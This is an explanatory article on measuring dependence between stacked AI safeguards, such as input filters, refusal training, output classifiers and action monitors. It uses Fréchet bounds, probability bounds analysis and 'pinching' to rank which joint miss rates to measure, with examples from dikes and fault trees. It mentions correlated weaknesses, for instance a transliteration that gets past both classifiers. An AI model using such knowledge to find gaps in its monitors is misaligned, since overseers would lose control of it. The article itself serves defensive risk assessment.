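# Choosing which dependencies between AI safeguards to measure first

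## Safeguard stacks, joint failure and the width of a risk interval

A safeguard is a component, such as a classifier, rule filter or human reviewer, meant to stop harmful requests, outputs or actions in an AI system. No safeguard stops everything, so developers combine several into a stack, and harm gets through only if all of them miss it. The remaining risk depends on how good each safeguard is alone and on how often the safeguards miss the same cases, which developers have measured far less. Without measuring these shared misses, developers can only estimate a range for the stack's failure probability. Measuring every combination takes a lot of work, so developers need to know which measurements would narrow the range most.

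A chatbot that can use tools may have several safeguards. An input filter reads each request first and may block it. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. An output classifier checks what the model writes. An action monitor checks any action the model proposes, such as running a command or making a payment, before it executes, and doubtful cases may go to a person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers and developers increasingly study and deploy such combinations, though attackers still succeed at a high rate.

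OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released Astra, a model with critical cyber capabilities, lists most of these parts. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI adds system-level classifiers, offline abuse detection, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorized. When a monitor pauses a task, the user may have to review the action. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its restrictions). The miss rate p_i of a safeguard i is the share of harmful cases it lets through when tested alone, so the model's miss rate on that set is 8.5%.

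Software agents often have a slightly different stack. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes a common one: a rule layer that matches patterns in the text of a proposed action, one or more language models that judge the action, and sometimes a human reviewer. The general principle is defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason, that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety.

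### When miss rates multiply

People who argue for stacking safeguards usually multiply the safeguards' miss rates. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do this with illustrative figures for direct prompt injection, in which a user types an instruction meant to override the system's own. The model refuses 60% of these attacks, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The miss rates are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Their product is 0.06, so 6% of the attacks get past all three.

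That multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The chance that two safeguards both miss equals the first's miss rate times the second's miss rate *on the cases that got past the first*. The second's overall miss rate can be used instead only if a miss by one carries no information about a miss by the other. There are good reasons to doubt this, because the cases that get past a safeguard are not a random sample of harmful cases. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that safeguards from the same model family tend to fail on the same input, and that a Telugu transliteration that defeats the input classifier will also defeat the output classifier.

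*CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, also starts by multiplying the layers' miss rates, but then questions the result because three of the layers share a semantic reading of the text and could fail together. It therefore uses a formula that moves from the independent product towards the miss rate of a single layer as an assumed correlation rises from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.3, the combined attack success rate is 0.8%. The formula is a reasonable way to see how sensitive the result is to correlation, but the 0.8% is a guess because it depends on a guessed correlation.

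*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) works out the direction of the error for positive dependence, where one component's failure makes another's more likely. Multiplying the components' individual probabilities then underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every component to work and overestimates the reliability of a system that needs only one. A safeguard stack is the second kind, so shared weaknesses make it more likely to fail than the product suggests.

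### The joint miss rate and phi

The quantity to measure is the joint miss rate, q_ij, which is the share of harmful cases that safeguards i and j both miss. Measuring it requires testing both safeguards on the same cases, because separate test reports give only the individual miss rates, p_i and p_j.

In an invented example, safeguard A misses 50 of 1,000 harmful cases (a miss rate of 0.05) and safeguard B misses 100 (0.10). If their misses were independent, 5 cases would get past both (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). But the same miss rates are equally compatible with B missing all 50 of the cases A misses, or none of them.

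| Arrangement | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 50 | 100 | 850 | −0.08 |
| Independence | 5 | 45 | 95 | 855 | 0 |
| Total overlap | 50 | 0 | 50 | 900 | 0.69 |

The last column is phi (φ), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no records, in this case "did A miss?" and "did B miss?":

φ = (q_ij − p_i p_j) / √( p_i (1 − p_i) p_j (1 − p_j) )

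The numerator is the gap between the joint miss rate and the independent product, and the denominator rescales it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) rearranges the same relation to give the joint miss rate as the product plus φ times that square root. For A and B, a φ of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.025, five times the independent figure. Adding a second safeguard still helps whenever it stops anything that the first lets through. Here, B would stop about half of A's misses, compared with nine-tenths if the two failed independently.

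φ is only 0.69 despite total overlap because it can reach 1 only if the two records are identical, and records with different numbers of misses can't be. For p_i ≤ p_j, the maximum is √( p_i (1 − p_j) / (p_j (1 − p_i)) ). The minimum is just below zero when miss rates are small. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, whose correlation can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. Putting −1 into the formula for that pair gives a joint probability of −0.124, which is impossible.

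This makes φ awkward for comparing pairs, because the same value can be close to the maximum for one pair and mid-range for another. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed cases where a difference in failure rates reversed the apparent order of two conditions. The joint miss rate is safer to use in a risk calculation.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

The example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the next harmful request gets past both safeguards is partly chance, and more testing will describe that variation better without removing it. The joint miss rate has a definite value for a given stack and population of cases, but nobody has measured it. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, call the first kind variability and the second incertitude. Measurement can in principle reduce incertitude, but generally not variability.

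Ferson and Siegrist describe a question posed to a mailing list of risk analysts: if one quantity is between 2 and 4 and another is between 3 and 5, what is their sum? Half of the replies gave a triangular distribution peaking at 7. This answer takes a common shortcut, which is to treat missing knowledge as chance by spreading probability evenly over each quantity's possible values. The other half said only that the sum is between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist side with the interval because nothing in the question makes 7 likelier than 5, though they admit that this view sometimes draws agitated criticism from probabilists. The same reasoning applies to A and B. The value of 0.005, which assumes independence, is one possibility within a range, and without evidence about the dependence there is no reason to favor it.

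### The Fréchet bounds

Two inequalities give the range exactly. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the best possible without information about dependence, although George Boole already had at least one of them in 1854. For two events with probabilities a and b:

- P(both happen) lies in [ max(0, a + b − 1), min(a, b) ]
- P(at least one happens) lies in [ max(a, b), min(1, a + b) ]

Two events cannot both happen more often than either one does, so P(both) is at most the smaller of a and b. Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so P(at least one) = a + b − P(both). This probability cannot exceed 1, so P(both) ≥ a + b − 1. P(both) also cannot be negative, so its lower bound is the larger of 0 and a + b − 1. Substituting the two extremes of P(both) into the equation gives the bounds for P(at least one). These ranges are the tightest possible without further information, because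 each endpoint occurs under some arrangement of the events.

For n events with probabilities a_1 to a_n the pattern carries over:

- P(all happen) lies in [ max(0, a_1 + … + a_n − (n − 1)), min(a_1, …, a_n) ]
- P(at least one happens) lies in [ max(a_1, …, a_n), min(1, a_1 + … + a_n) ]

The joint miss rate for A and B could therefore be anywhere in [0, 0.05], whereas it would be 0.005 if they were independent. In *R-BED*, a proposed framework for authorizing AI deployments, Srivastava (2026) recommends using this kind of interval for any two controls unless someone has demonstrated their independence.

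For a stack of n safeguards, the lower end of the interval is zero unless the miss rates add up to more than n − 1, which can't happen if the safeguards mostly work. The upper end is the miss rate of the best safeguard. A stack of five therefore has no better guarantee than its best member alone, and adding a sixth improves the guarantee only if its miss rate is lower than those of the other five.

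The "at least one" bounds matter when harm can arise in several ways. A harm pathway is one sequence of events leading to harm, guarded by its own set of safeguards, and the system fails if any pathway fails. If two pathways fail with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002, the chance that at least one fails lies in [0.002, 0.003], and the chance that both fail lies in [0, 0.001]. The intervals are equally wide, but the first determines the probability to within a factor of 1.5, while the second runs from zero to 500 times the value under independence.

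### The risk interval

Most real systems mix the two, since all the safeguards on a pathway must miss for that pathway to fail, and one failed pathway is enough for the system to fail. Probability bounds analysis combines interval arithmetic with probability theory to carry intervals like these through a whole model without making assumptions about unknown dependence. It also handles uncertain distributions by enclosing them between a lower and an upper curve. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), a recent use of the method, covers the case where an analyst can't defend any particular dependence model. The analyst keeps the separate distributions fixed and searches every joint distribution compatible with them for the extreme results.

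For a safeguard stack, the output is a risk interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest system failure probability consistent with what the analyst knows. Its width is the upper end minus the lower end, which is 0.05 for A and B.

Vague knowledge about dependence doesn't help much. Suppose an analyst can argue only that A and B are not negatively dependent. Ferson and colleagues show that this raises the lower end to the independent product, so the interval becomes [0.005, 0.05]. Its width falls by a tenth, but the upper end, which is the worrying one, stays the same.

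A common complaint is that such intervals are too wide to use. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that for four components that each work 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four work is zero, which they call "right and useless". Ferson and colleagues accept that the intervals can get wide, but say the analyst must justify a narrower one with evidence about the probabilities or the dependence. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Bhardwaj and colleagues also use evidence to tighten the bounds, by measuring some of the joint behaviour.

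### Which pair comes first?

A stack of n safeguards contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five safeguards and 21 for the seven that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. Any case that gets past the whole stack also gets past every pair in it, so measuring the joint miss rate of even one pair gives an upper bound on the stack's miss rate.

Showing that a failure rate is low takes many trials, though. Srivastava gives the number of independent trials needed, if none fails, for 95% confidence that the rate is below a given level: 29 for 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. By the same formula, showing that A and B's joint miss rate is below 0.005 would take 598 harmful cases without a joint miss. If the true rate were exactly 0.005, that many cases would produce about three joint misses on average, so the test would usually fail.

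When every safeguard is software, measuring their dependencies may be manageable. Yang ran a rule layer and four AI judges over the same 1,119 agent actions, which gives data on every pair. Human review is harder to measure. Srivastava would credit it only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload, so a test of 598 cases requires 598 careful reviews, and a major change to either safeguard in a pair can invalidate the result.

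A developer who can't run all the joint tests has to choose among them knowing only each safeguard's separate miss rate and perhaps something about how the safeguards work. Yang's measurements suggest that the choice matters, since some pairs were close to independent and others were far from it. Probability bounds analysis offers a way to choose, called pinching. The analyst hypothetically replaces one unknown with a more precise value and records how much the risk interval narrows.

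## How pinching estimates what a missing fact is worth

*Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) describes pinching in a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the result with every uncertain item left uncertain. This is the baseline, T.
2. Replace one uncertain item with something more precise, and leave the others alone.
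3. Calculate the result again. Call it R.
4. Work out the reduction, 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T)) percent, where unc( ) is whatever measure of uncertainty the analyst has chosen.
5. Restore the item, do the same for each of the others, and rank them by their reductions.

Suppose testing has narrowed safeguard A's miss rate only to between 0.03 and 0.05 and safeguard B's to between 0.08 and 0.10, and nobody has tested the two together. Their joint miss rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The table shows the effect of fixing each unknown in turn.

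| Item fixed | Pinching target | Risk interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | [0, 0.05] | – |
| A's miss rate | 0.04 | [0, 0.04] | 20% |
| B's miss rate | 0.09 | [0, 0.05] | 0% |
| Dependence | Independence | [0.0024, 0.005] | 95% |
| Dependence | B misses everything A misses | [0.03, 0.05] | 60% |

More data on B alone would not help, because A is the better safeguard and its miss rate sets the upper end of the range. Knowing the dependence helps most under either target, although the two targets give very different risks. This is unsurprising with only two safeguards, since a joint test would measure the stack's miss rate directly. The ranking becomes useful in larger systems, where one joint test measures only part of the total.

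The pinched interval always lies inside the baseline interval, because the target is one of the possibilities the baseline covers. So in an exact calculation, pinching can narrow the interval or leave its width unchanged, but it can't widen it.

Pinching differs from the more familiar practice of varying one input while holding the rest at their best guesses. *Probability Bounds Analysis as a general approach to sensitivity analysis* (Aughenbaugh and Paredis, 2007) shows how that practice can mislead. In its example, the value of the first option minus the value of the second is 2x − 3y − 3, where x lies between 3 and 5 and y between 2 and 7. The best guesses are 4 and 5. Varying x and y one at a time gives differences from −16 to −1, so the second option always looks better. But if x is 5 and y is 2, the difference is +1 and the first option is better. Pinching would include this case because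 its baseline lets all the inputs vary together, and each later step fixes only one of them.

### What to fix, and how to measure the change

Ferson and Tucker describe four kinds of replacement for an uncertain item:

- **A single value.** This removes both the lack of knowledge and any chance variation.
- **A precise probability distribution.** The item still varies by chance, but the analyst now knows exactly how.
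- **A range containing one constant.** The analyst assumes that the item doesn't vary at all, but still doesn't know its value.
- **Anything less uncertain than before.** This is the general case, and it includes the other three.

The choice depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Removing lack of knowledge is useful for planning research, while removing chance variation is useful for planning engineering work, even when that variation could never be removed in reality. For example, no test will make every wave the same height, but an engineer might want to know how much a calmer sea would help.

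A joint miss rate is unknown but doesn't vary by chance, so fixing it to a single number makes sense. A real test would leave some sampling error, though, so replacing the unknown rate with a narrower interval is closer to what a developer would get, and it gives a smaller reduction. Fixing a dependence, as in the last two rows of the table, belongs to the general case, because the analyst replaces all possible relations between two items with a single relation.

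The analyst also has to choose a measure of uncertainty. Ferson and Tucker mostly use breadth, which is the area between the lower and upper curves that enclose an uncertain distribution. If we know only an interval for a quantity, those curves are two vertical lines of height 1, and the area between them equals the distance between them. For a single failure probability, breadth is therefore the width of the risk interval.

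Variance, entropy and range are alternatives to breadth, which is zero for any precise distribution, however spread out it is. Range is the same for all distributions with the same endpoints. Variance and entropy are single numbers for a precise distribution, but they usually become intervals when the distribution is uncertain. Aughenbaugh and Paredis found no consensus on a best measure.

The choice of uncertainty measure can change the answer a lot. In one of Ferson and Tucker's examples, removing the chance variation from one of two added quantities cuts the breadth of the sum by 32%, but it cuts the largest possible variance of the sum by about 65%, from 3.42 to 1.2.

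Ferson (2018), in *SIPTA Summer School*, gives an example that resembles a safeguard stack more closely. An uncontrolled fire needs an ignition source, plenty of fuel, late detection and a failed suppression system. With no assumption about dependence, the probability of a fire could be as high as 0.05. If the four events are independent, it can't exceed 0.011, so assuming independence cuts the range by 78%. The interval for the mean probability shrinks by 97%, from [0, 0.04] to [0.00006, 0.00119]. These reductions show that dependence matters here, but not which relation to study first, because the calculation assumes independence among all four events at once.

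### An unknown relation can matter as much as an unknown quantity

Ferson and Tucker ran eight small studies, most of them on the sum of the same two invented quantities, X and Y. X is spread evenly from a minimum somewhere between 4 and 5 to a maximum somewhere between 5 and 6. Y follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between 8 and 9.

With no assumption about how X and Y depend on each other, the area between the bounds on their sum is 3.05. If they're independent, it's 2.12. Replacing the unknown dependence with independence is itself a pinching, and it removes 30.5% of the uncertainty. Replacing either X or Y with a precise distribution removes 32.8%, so learning how the two quantities are related would reduce the uncertainty almost as much as learning the exact distribution of one of them.

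These figures depend on the targets, which the analyst has to guess, so Ferson and Tucker tried other targets consistent with what was known about each item.

| Item fixed | Baseline | Reduction at first target | Range over targets tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Independence (2.12) | 47.1% | 46.2–50.4% |
| Y | Independence (2.12) | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| X | No assumption (3.05) | 32.8% | 0–65.6% |
| Y | No assumption (3.05) | 32.8% | 32.8% |
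| Dependence | No assumption (3.05) | 30.5% | 30.4–32.5% |

In the third row, the reduction depends on what a study finds about X. If X turned out to be spread evenly from 4 to 6, the sum would not narrow at all. X would still cover its whole original range, and with the dependence unknown, its values could still pair up with Y's in ways that reach the original bounds. If X turned out to be exactly 5, the reduction would be 65.6%. A study of X could therefore remove most of the uncertainty or none of it, whereas a study of the dependence would remove a little under a third for every target they tried.

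However, the range for the dependence may be incomplete. Ferson and Tucker varied the correlation from −1 to +1 within a few standard families of dependence. The largest reduction came when one quantity always rose, or always fell, with the other. The smallest came from an intermediate dependence with a correlation of −0.64, so checking only the extremes and independence would have missed it. Two continuous quantities can be related in infinitely many other ways, and no simulation can sample them all. The true range is at least as wide as 30.4% to 32.5%, and nobody has ruled out a wider one.

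This is less of a problem for two safeguards with known miss rates, because a single number, the joint miss rate, fully describes the relation between them. An analyst can try values across the whole range between the Fréchet bounds.

Reporting a range also guards against choosing a target for the result it gives. Ferson and Tucker list gaming among the pitfalls of pinching, since people with different interests may prefer different targets. If one item's range lies entirely above another's, the choice of target can't reverse their order. Aughenbaugh and Paredis give an example in which pinching one input would remove 30–50% of the uncertainty and pinching another would remove 10–15%. Studying the first is probably the better use of money if the two studies cost about the same. When the ranges overlap, the order depends on facts that nobody has yet.

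### Which measurement would help most for a dike?

Ferson and Tucker also applied pinching to a sea dike with a protective facing of blocks. They used a formula for the dike's strength minus the stress on it:

Z = ΔD − H tan(α) / (M cos(α) √s)

Here Δ is the relative density of the blocks, D their thickness, H the wave height, α the slope of the facing and s the steepness of the waves. The factor M represents the analysts' doubt about the formula itself. The dike fails if Z is negative.

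Four of the inputs were plain intervals, such as 3.0 to 5.2 for M. Wave height and steepness vary with the weather, so they had distributions of known shape but uncertain parameters. Assuming all six inputs were independent, the analysis put the failure probability between 0 and 0.044. An ordinary simulation, which replaced each interval with a uniform distribution and used midpoints for the uncertain parameters, gave about 0.000014. That figure is within those bounds, but it depends on choices the data didn't support.

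The next step was to fix each input in turn, first at a central target and then at every target within the stated limits.

| Input fixed | Reduction at central target | Range over targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model factor, M | 53% | 41–60% |
| Wave height, H | 23% | 15–30% |
| Block thickness, D | 10% | 9.2–11% |
| Slope, α | 6.5% | 3.8–9.1% |
| Block density, Δ | 5.5% | 4.7–5.7% |
| Wave steepness, s | 3.6% | 2.0–5.2% |

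The top three inputs rank in the same order for every target. The lowest figure for M is 41%, well above the highest for wave height, 30%. The lowest for wave height is 15%, above the highest for block thickness, 11%. Block thickness only narrowly stays third, because its lowest figure is 9.2% and the highest for slope is 9.1%. The last three inputs have overlapping ranges, so their order could change with the target. This matters little in practice, because none of them would remove as much as 10% of the uncertainty.

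These ranges are more reliable than the one for the dependence of X and Y, because the possible targets were easier to search. But they still depend on assumptions about shape. For wave height and steepness, the search covered only distributions from the stated families.

The model factor's first place is slightly awkward because an engineer can't measure M as they would a block of stone. Narrowing it would mean testing or improving the formula. M is also of little use for controlling the dike. A unit change in wave steepness affects Z far more than a unit change in M, yet steepness ranks last because the analysts already know it fairly well. A derivative measures how strongly an input affects the result. Pinching also accounts for how much is left to learn about that input, which is what someone planning a measurement needs to know.

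This case shows only a limited amount about failure probabilities, for two reasons. First, the reductions are in the breadth of the whole distribution of Z, and a ranking based only on the chance that Z is negative could be different. Second, the ranking leaves out dependence. Without the assumption that the inputs are independent, the upper end of the interval for the failure probability rises from 0.044 to about 0.24, so assuming independence removes about 82% of the wider interval. That is larger than any reduction in the table, but it isn't directly comparable because it uses a different measure and fixes all the relations between inputs at once.

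### Why the reductions need not sum to 100%

The central reductions for the dike sum to 101.6%. They aren't shares of a total, so the excess over 100% isn't a rounding error.

Ferson and Tucker give the example of multiplying three quantities, each between 0 and 2, so the product lies between 0 and 8. Fixing any one of them at its midpoint, 1, cuts the interval to [0, 4], a reduction of 50%. The three reductions therefore sum to 150%. With ten such quantities, each reduction would still be 50%, and the sum would be 500%.

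The expectation that reductions should sum to 100% comes from variance. When independent quantities are added together, their variances add up to the variance of the total, so each contributes a share. The researcher Andres had argued on this basis that no more than ten inputs can each contribute at least 10% of a model's uncertainty. Ferson and Tucker call the belief that other measures also divide this way the "anova myth", after analysis of variance. They draw an analogy with the US Senate, where any of the hundred members can hold up a bill by filibuster. Each member is therefore influential, but nobody would expect their influence to sum to 100%.

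In some calculations, the reductions from fixing each input separately sum to 100%. In the example from Aughenbaugh and Paredis, fixing x at 4 removes 21% of the interval's width and fixing y at 5 removes 79%, because the formula only adds and subtracts plain intervals. Reductions in the breadth of an uncertain distribution don't always sum to 100%, even when the formula is simple addition. With X and Y independent, the reductions are 47.1% and 47.2%, which sum to 94.3%.

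A developer with a budget for two measurements therefore can't add the two separate reductions. In the product of three quantities, fixing two of them leaves the interval [0, 2], a combined reduction of 75%, although the separate reductions add up to 100%. The analyst has to fix both items together and recalculate.

### Freezing inputs, and later work

In a related practice called freezing, engineers hold one input constant, rerun the model and see how much the spread of the output shrinks. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random inputs, an analyst can freeze an input at many values and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its value. An analyst who has only bounds lacks these probabilities, which is another reason to report the range of reductions.

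Oberguggenberger, King and Schmelzer (2007), in *Imprecise probability methods for sensitivity analysis in engineering*, froze inputs in a simplified model of part of a space launcher. The model's output was the load level at which the structure fails. They compared three inputs: a large booster load on one side, a smaller booster load on the opposite side, and the temperature of one cylinder. The two loads could vary separately in one version of the analysis and were closely linked in another. The reductions below are calculated from the uncertainty scores they report.

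| Input frozen | Loads vary separately | Loads closely linked |
|---|---|---|
| Larger booster load | 73% | 79% |
| Smaller booster load | 3% | 76% |
| Cylinder temperature | 14% | 25% |

The smaller load goes from last place to a close second, although its range is the same in both versions. When the loads move together, fixing the smaller one also nearly fixes the larger one. Oberguggenberger and colleagues chose the strength of this link as an illustration and didn't measure it. Their result shows that a different assumption about dependence can produce a different ranking of inputs, so it is risky to choose that assumption for convenience.

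It also shows how much computation the method can take. Each run of the simplified model took an hour, and the analysis needed 125 runs to cover three inputs. The full model took about 32 hours per run, which made a classical analysis of the complete structure impractical. Aughenbaugh and Paredis likewise note that pinching takes much more computation than varying one input at a time. A safeguard stack takes less computation to analyze, because its failure probability can be calculated from simple combinations of events, without physical simulation.

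A more recent paper, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, makes it possible to compare unknown dependencies directly. It doesn't use the term pinching, but it recalculates one model under eleven sets of dependence assumptions. The model concerns how many animals to test in an imported herd. It pairs the probability of infection with the cost of an outbreak, and the test's sensitivity (the share of diseased animals it detects) with its specificity (the share of healthy animals it clears).

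If the relation between infection and outbreak cost and the relation between sensitivity and specificity are both unknown, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 0.500. Treating infection and outbreak cost as independent lowers the upper end to 0.475, a reduction of 5%. Using the paper's correlation model for them instead lowers it to 0.462, a reduction of about 8%. Fixing the relation between sensitivity and specificity leaves the upper end at 0.500. An analyst who could study only one of these relations should therefore study the one between infection and outbreak cost.

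The relation between the two pairs may matter more than the relation inside either one. With the dependence inside each pair already fixed, assuming no link between the pairs lowered the upper end from 0.525 to 0.475, or about 10%. This comparison starts from a different baseline, so the 10% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures. Very small differences in these results are probably numerical error. In one case, fixing an additional relation raised the upper end from 0.462 to 0.463, which couldn't happen in an exact calculation.

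*Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (2017) cites pinching but instead extends Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a result among its inputs, to uncertain distributions. It describes the literature on sensitivity analysis with imprecise probabilities as still small. Another alternative, value-of-information analysis, estimates how much a finding would improve a decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, adapts it to cases where the evidence supports a whole set of probability distributions.

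There is still little evidence that pinching is a good way to choose measurements. Ferson and Tucker themselves called for research to establish that using it is "indeed a good idea", to compare it with other methods, and to find guaranteed bounds on the reductions. The dike, launcher and herd studies show that analysts can calculate a ranking, and the dike study shows that part of a ranking can hold for every target. In none of the three did analysts then take real measurements to check whether the top-ranked item narrowed the result most. The arithmetic is sound if the model's structure and bounds are correct, so the weak points are the model and the targets. Analysts can check both more easily when the system is a set of yes-or-no failures, as in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure.

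## Fixing one relation at a time in a fault tree

Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event, the top event, and works down to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins two events if either is enough to cause the event above them, and an AND gate joins them if both must happen. A safeguard stack is an AND gate, and a set of harm pathways is an OR gate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

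Every gate has its own relation between the two events it joins, so an analyst can pinch the gates one by one.

### The pressure tank

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) analyzes a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing switch S1. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens and releases relay K2, which cuts power to the pump. If the pressure switch sticks, a timer relay should open after 60 seconds of continuous pumping and release relay K1, which shuts the system down.

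The tank can rupture because it is defective, or because K2 jams and the pump never stops. It can also rupture if the pressure switch sticks and the emergency shutdown fails too, because the timer, K1 or S1 is stuck. With T for the tank, S for the pressure switch and R for the timer relay, the logic is:

rupture = T or (K2 or (S and (S1 or (K1 or R))))

The failure probabilities are easiest to read as failures per million demands on the system.

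| Component | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| Tank, T | 5 |
| Relay K2 | 30 |
| Pressure switch, S | 100 |
| Start switch, S1 | 30 |
| Relay K1 | 30 |
| Timer relay, R | 100 |

If all the failures are independent, the tank ruptures about 35 times per million demands (3.5 × 10⁻⁵). The handbook gives 34, but its terms add up to 35. Ferson and colleagues recalculated the result under weaker assumptions.

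| Assumption about dependence | Ruptures per million |
|---|---|
| Everything independent | About 35 |
| Mixed knowledge | 34.99 to 35.04 |
| Mixed knowledge, but nothing known at the AND gate | 35 to 135 |
| Nothing known anywhere | 30 to 140 |

In the mixed case, the analyst knows that T is independent of everything else, that S1 is independent of K1 and R, and that K1 and R overlap as much as possible. The analyst also knows that S and the shutdown failure are mildly correlated, but knows nothing about how K2 relates to the events below it. In the third row, the analyst knows all of this except how S relates to the shutdown failure, and the interval is about 2,000 times wider.

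### Pinching the five gates

Ferson and colleagues didn't rank the gates, but their inputs are enough to do it. The baseline assumes nothing about any relation and applies the Fréchet bounds from the bottom of the tree upwards, in failures per million:

1. K1 or R fails: [100, 130].
2. S1 fails, or the event in step 1 happens: [100, 160]. This is the shutdown failure.
3. S fails and the shutdown fails: [0, 100].
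4. K2 fails, or the event in step 3 happens: [30, 130].
5. T fails, or the event in step 4 happens: [30, 135].

The baseline width is therefore 105. The published upper end of 140 is 135 after rounding.

If S and the shutdown fail independently, step 3 becomes a multiplication, and the two fail together between 0.01 and 0.016 times per million. Adding K2 gives [30, 30.016], and adding T gives [30, 35.016]. The width falls from 105 to about 5, a reduction of 95%.

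The same calculation for each gate gives the following ranking. The last column covers every possible joint failure rate for the two events at the gate.

| Relation fixed | Result under independence | Reduction | Range over targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S with the shutdown failure (AND) | [30, 35.016] | 95.2% | 66.7–95.2% |
| T with everything below it (top OR) | [35, 135] | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| K2 with everything below it (OR) | [30, 134.997] | 0.003% | 0–28.6% |
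| S1 with "K1 or R fails" (OR) | [30, 135] | 0% | 0% |
| K1 with R (OR) | [30, 135] | 0% | 0% |

Learning how often S and the shutdown fail together always removes at least two thirds of the uncertainty, which is the 66.7% in the first row. If they fail together q times per million, the result ranges from the larger of 30 and q up to 35 + q. The width of that range grows with q until q reaches 30, then stays at 35, which is a third of the baseline width. Even if the shutdown fails every time S does, the result is [100, 135], which is much more worrying than the baseline but also much narrower.

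Independence is a poor target for the K2 gate because it barely narrows the interval. Two rare, independent events almost never coincide, so the chance that at least one happens is nearly the sum of their probabilities, which is already the upper Fréchet bound. The interval narrows noticeably only if K2's failures overlap heavily with the failures below it. With complete overlap, the upper end falls from 135 to 105, which gives the 28.6%. An analyst who tried only independence would have ranked this gate below the top gate, although it could matter six times as much.

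Some knowledge of the equipment can help in choosing which dependencies to measure. Ferson and colleagues suggest that failures of parts from one vendor, or with the same repair history, may be closer to total overlap than to independence. But two redundant safety systems may rarely fail together if one always activates first for a particular kind of event, because each system then wears out under different conditions.

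### Why the AND gate comes first

For two rare events, the width of the Fréchet interval is the smaller of the two probabilities at both AND and OR gates. AND gates therefore don't always matter most. In this tree, the smaller probability can be as high as 100 at the AND gate, 30 at the K2 gate and 5 at the top gate. Dividing each by the baseline width of 105 gives 95.2%, 28.6% and 4.8%, the largest reductions in the table.

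The two lowest gates are an exception. The smaller input probability at each is 30 per million, but the resulting uncertainty doesn't widen the range at the top of the tree. The pressure switch fails 100 times per million, so it and the shutdown can't fail together more often than that. The shutdown fails at least 100 times per million because the timer alone does, so the bounds on the joint failure rate are the same whether the shutdown's true rate is 100 or 160.

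Different component probabilities would change the ranking. If the pressure switch failed only once per million, the baseline would be [30, 36]. Fixing the AND gate to independence would remove 17% of the width, while fixing the top OR gate would remove 83%.

The ranking also differs from the usual ranking of what causes failures. Vesely and colleagues divide the failure probability among the tree's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures that cause the top event. The five sets are T alone, K2 alone, and S paired with each of S1, K1 and R. Assuming independence, they attribute 86% of the risk to K2, 14% to T and less than 0.1% to S with R. The AND gate, which comes first for measurement, therefore contributes almost nothing to the expected number of ruptures. K2 causes most of them, but the analyst already knows how often it fails. The figure of less than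 0.1% depends on S and the shutdown failing independently, and the analyst doesn't know whether they do.

Vesely and colleagues suggest replacing K2 with a pair of relays. Suppose each new relay sticks 30 times per million and both must stick for the pump to keep running. If nobody knows how often both stick at once, the interval becomes [5, 135]. The lower end improves, but the upper end stays the same because the second relay may stick whenever the first does. The handbook's general advice is to put AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible, so that no single failure is enough. That's sensible, but each new AND gate adds a joint failure rate that someone has to measure before the benefit is certain.

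### Correlations and uncertain probabilities

A study that finds the joint failure rate itself guarantees a reduction of at least two thirds. If the study finds only φ, the correlation between the two failure records, the reduction can be as low as 47%, because converting φ into a joint failure rate requires the probability of a shutdown failure, which is still known only to be between 100 and 160 per million. The worst case is a φ of about 0.79, which leaves the interval [79, 135].

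"Correlation" can also mean different things. In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) recalculated the tank's rupture probability with a correlation of 0.15 at the AND gate, the same value Ferson and colleagues used in their mixed case. When both groups used intervals for the component probabilities, the upper end of the result was 41 ruptures per million in the earlier work and 66 in the later one.

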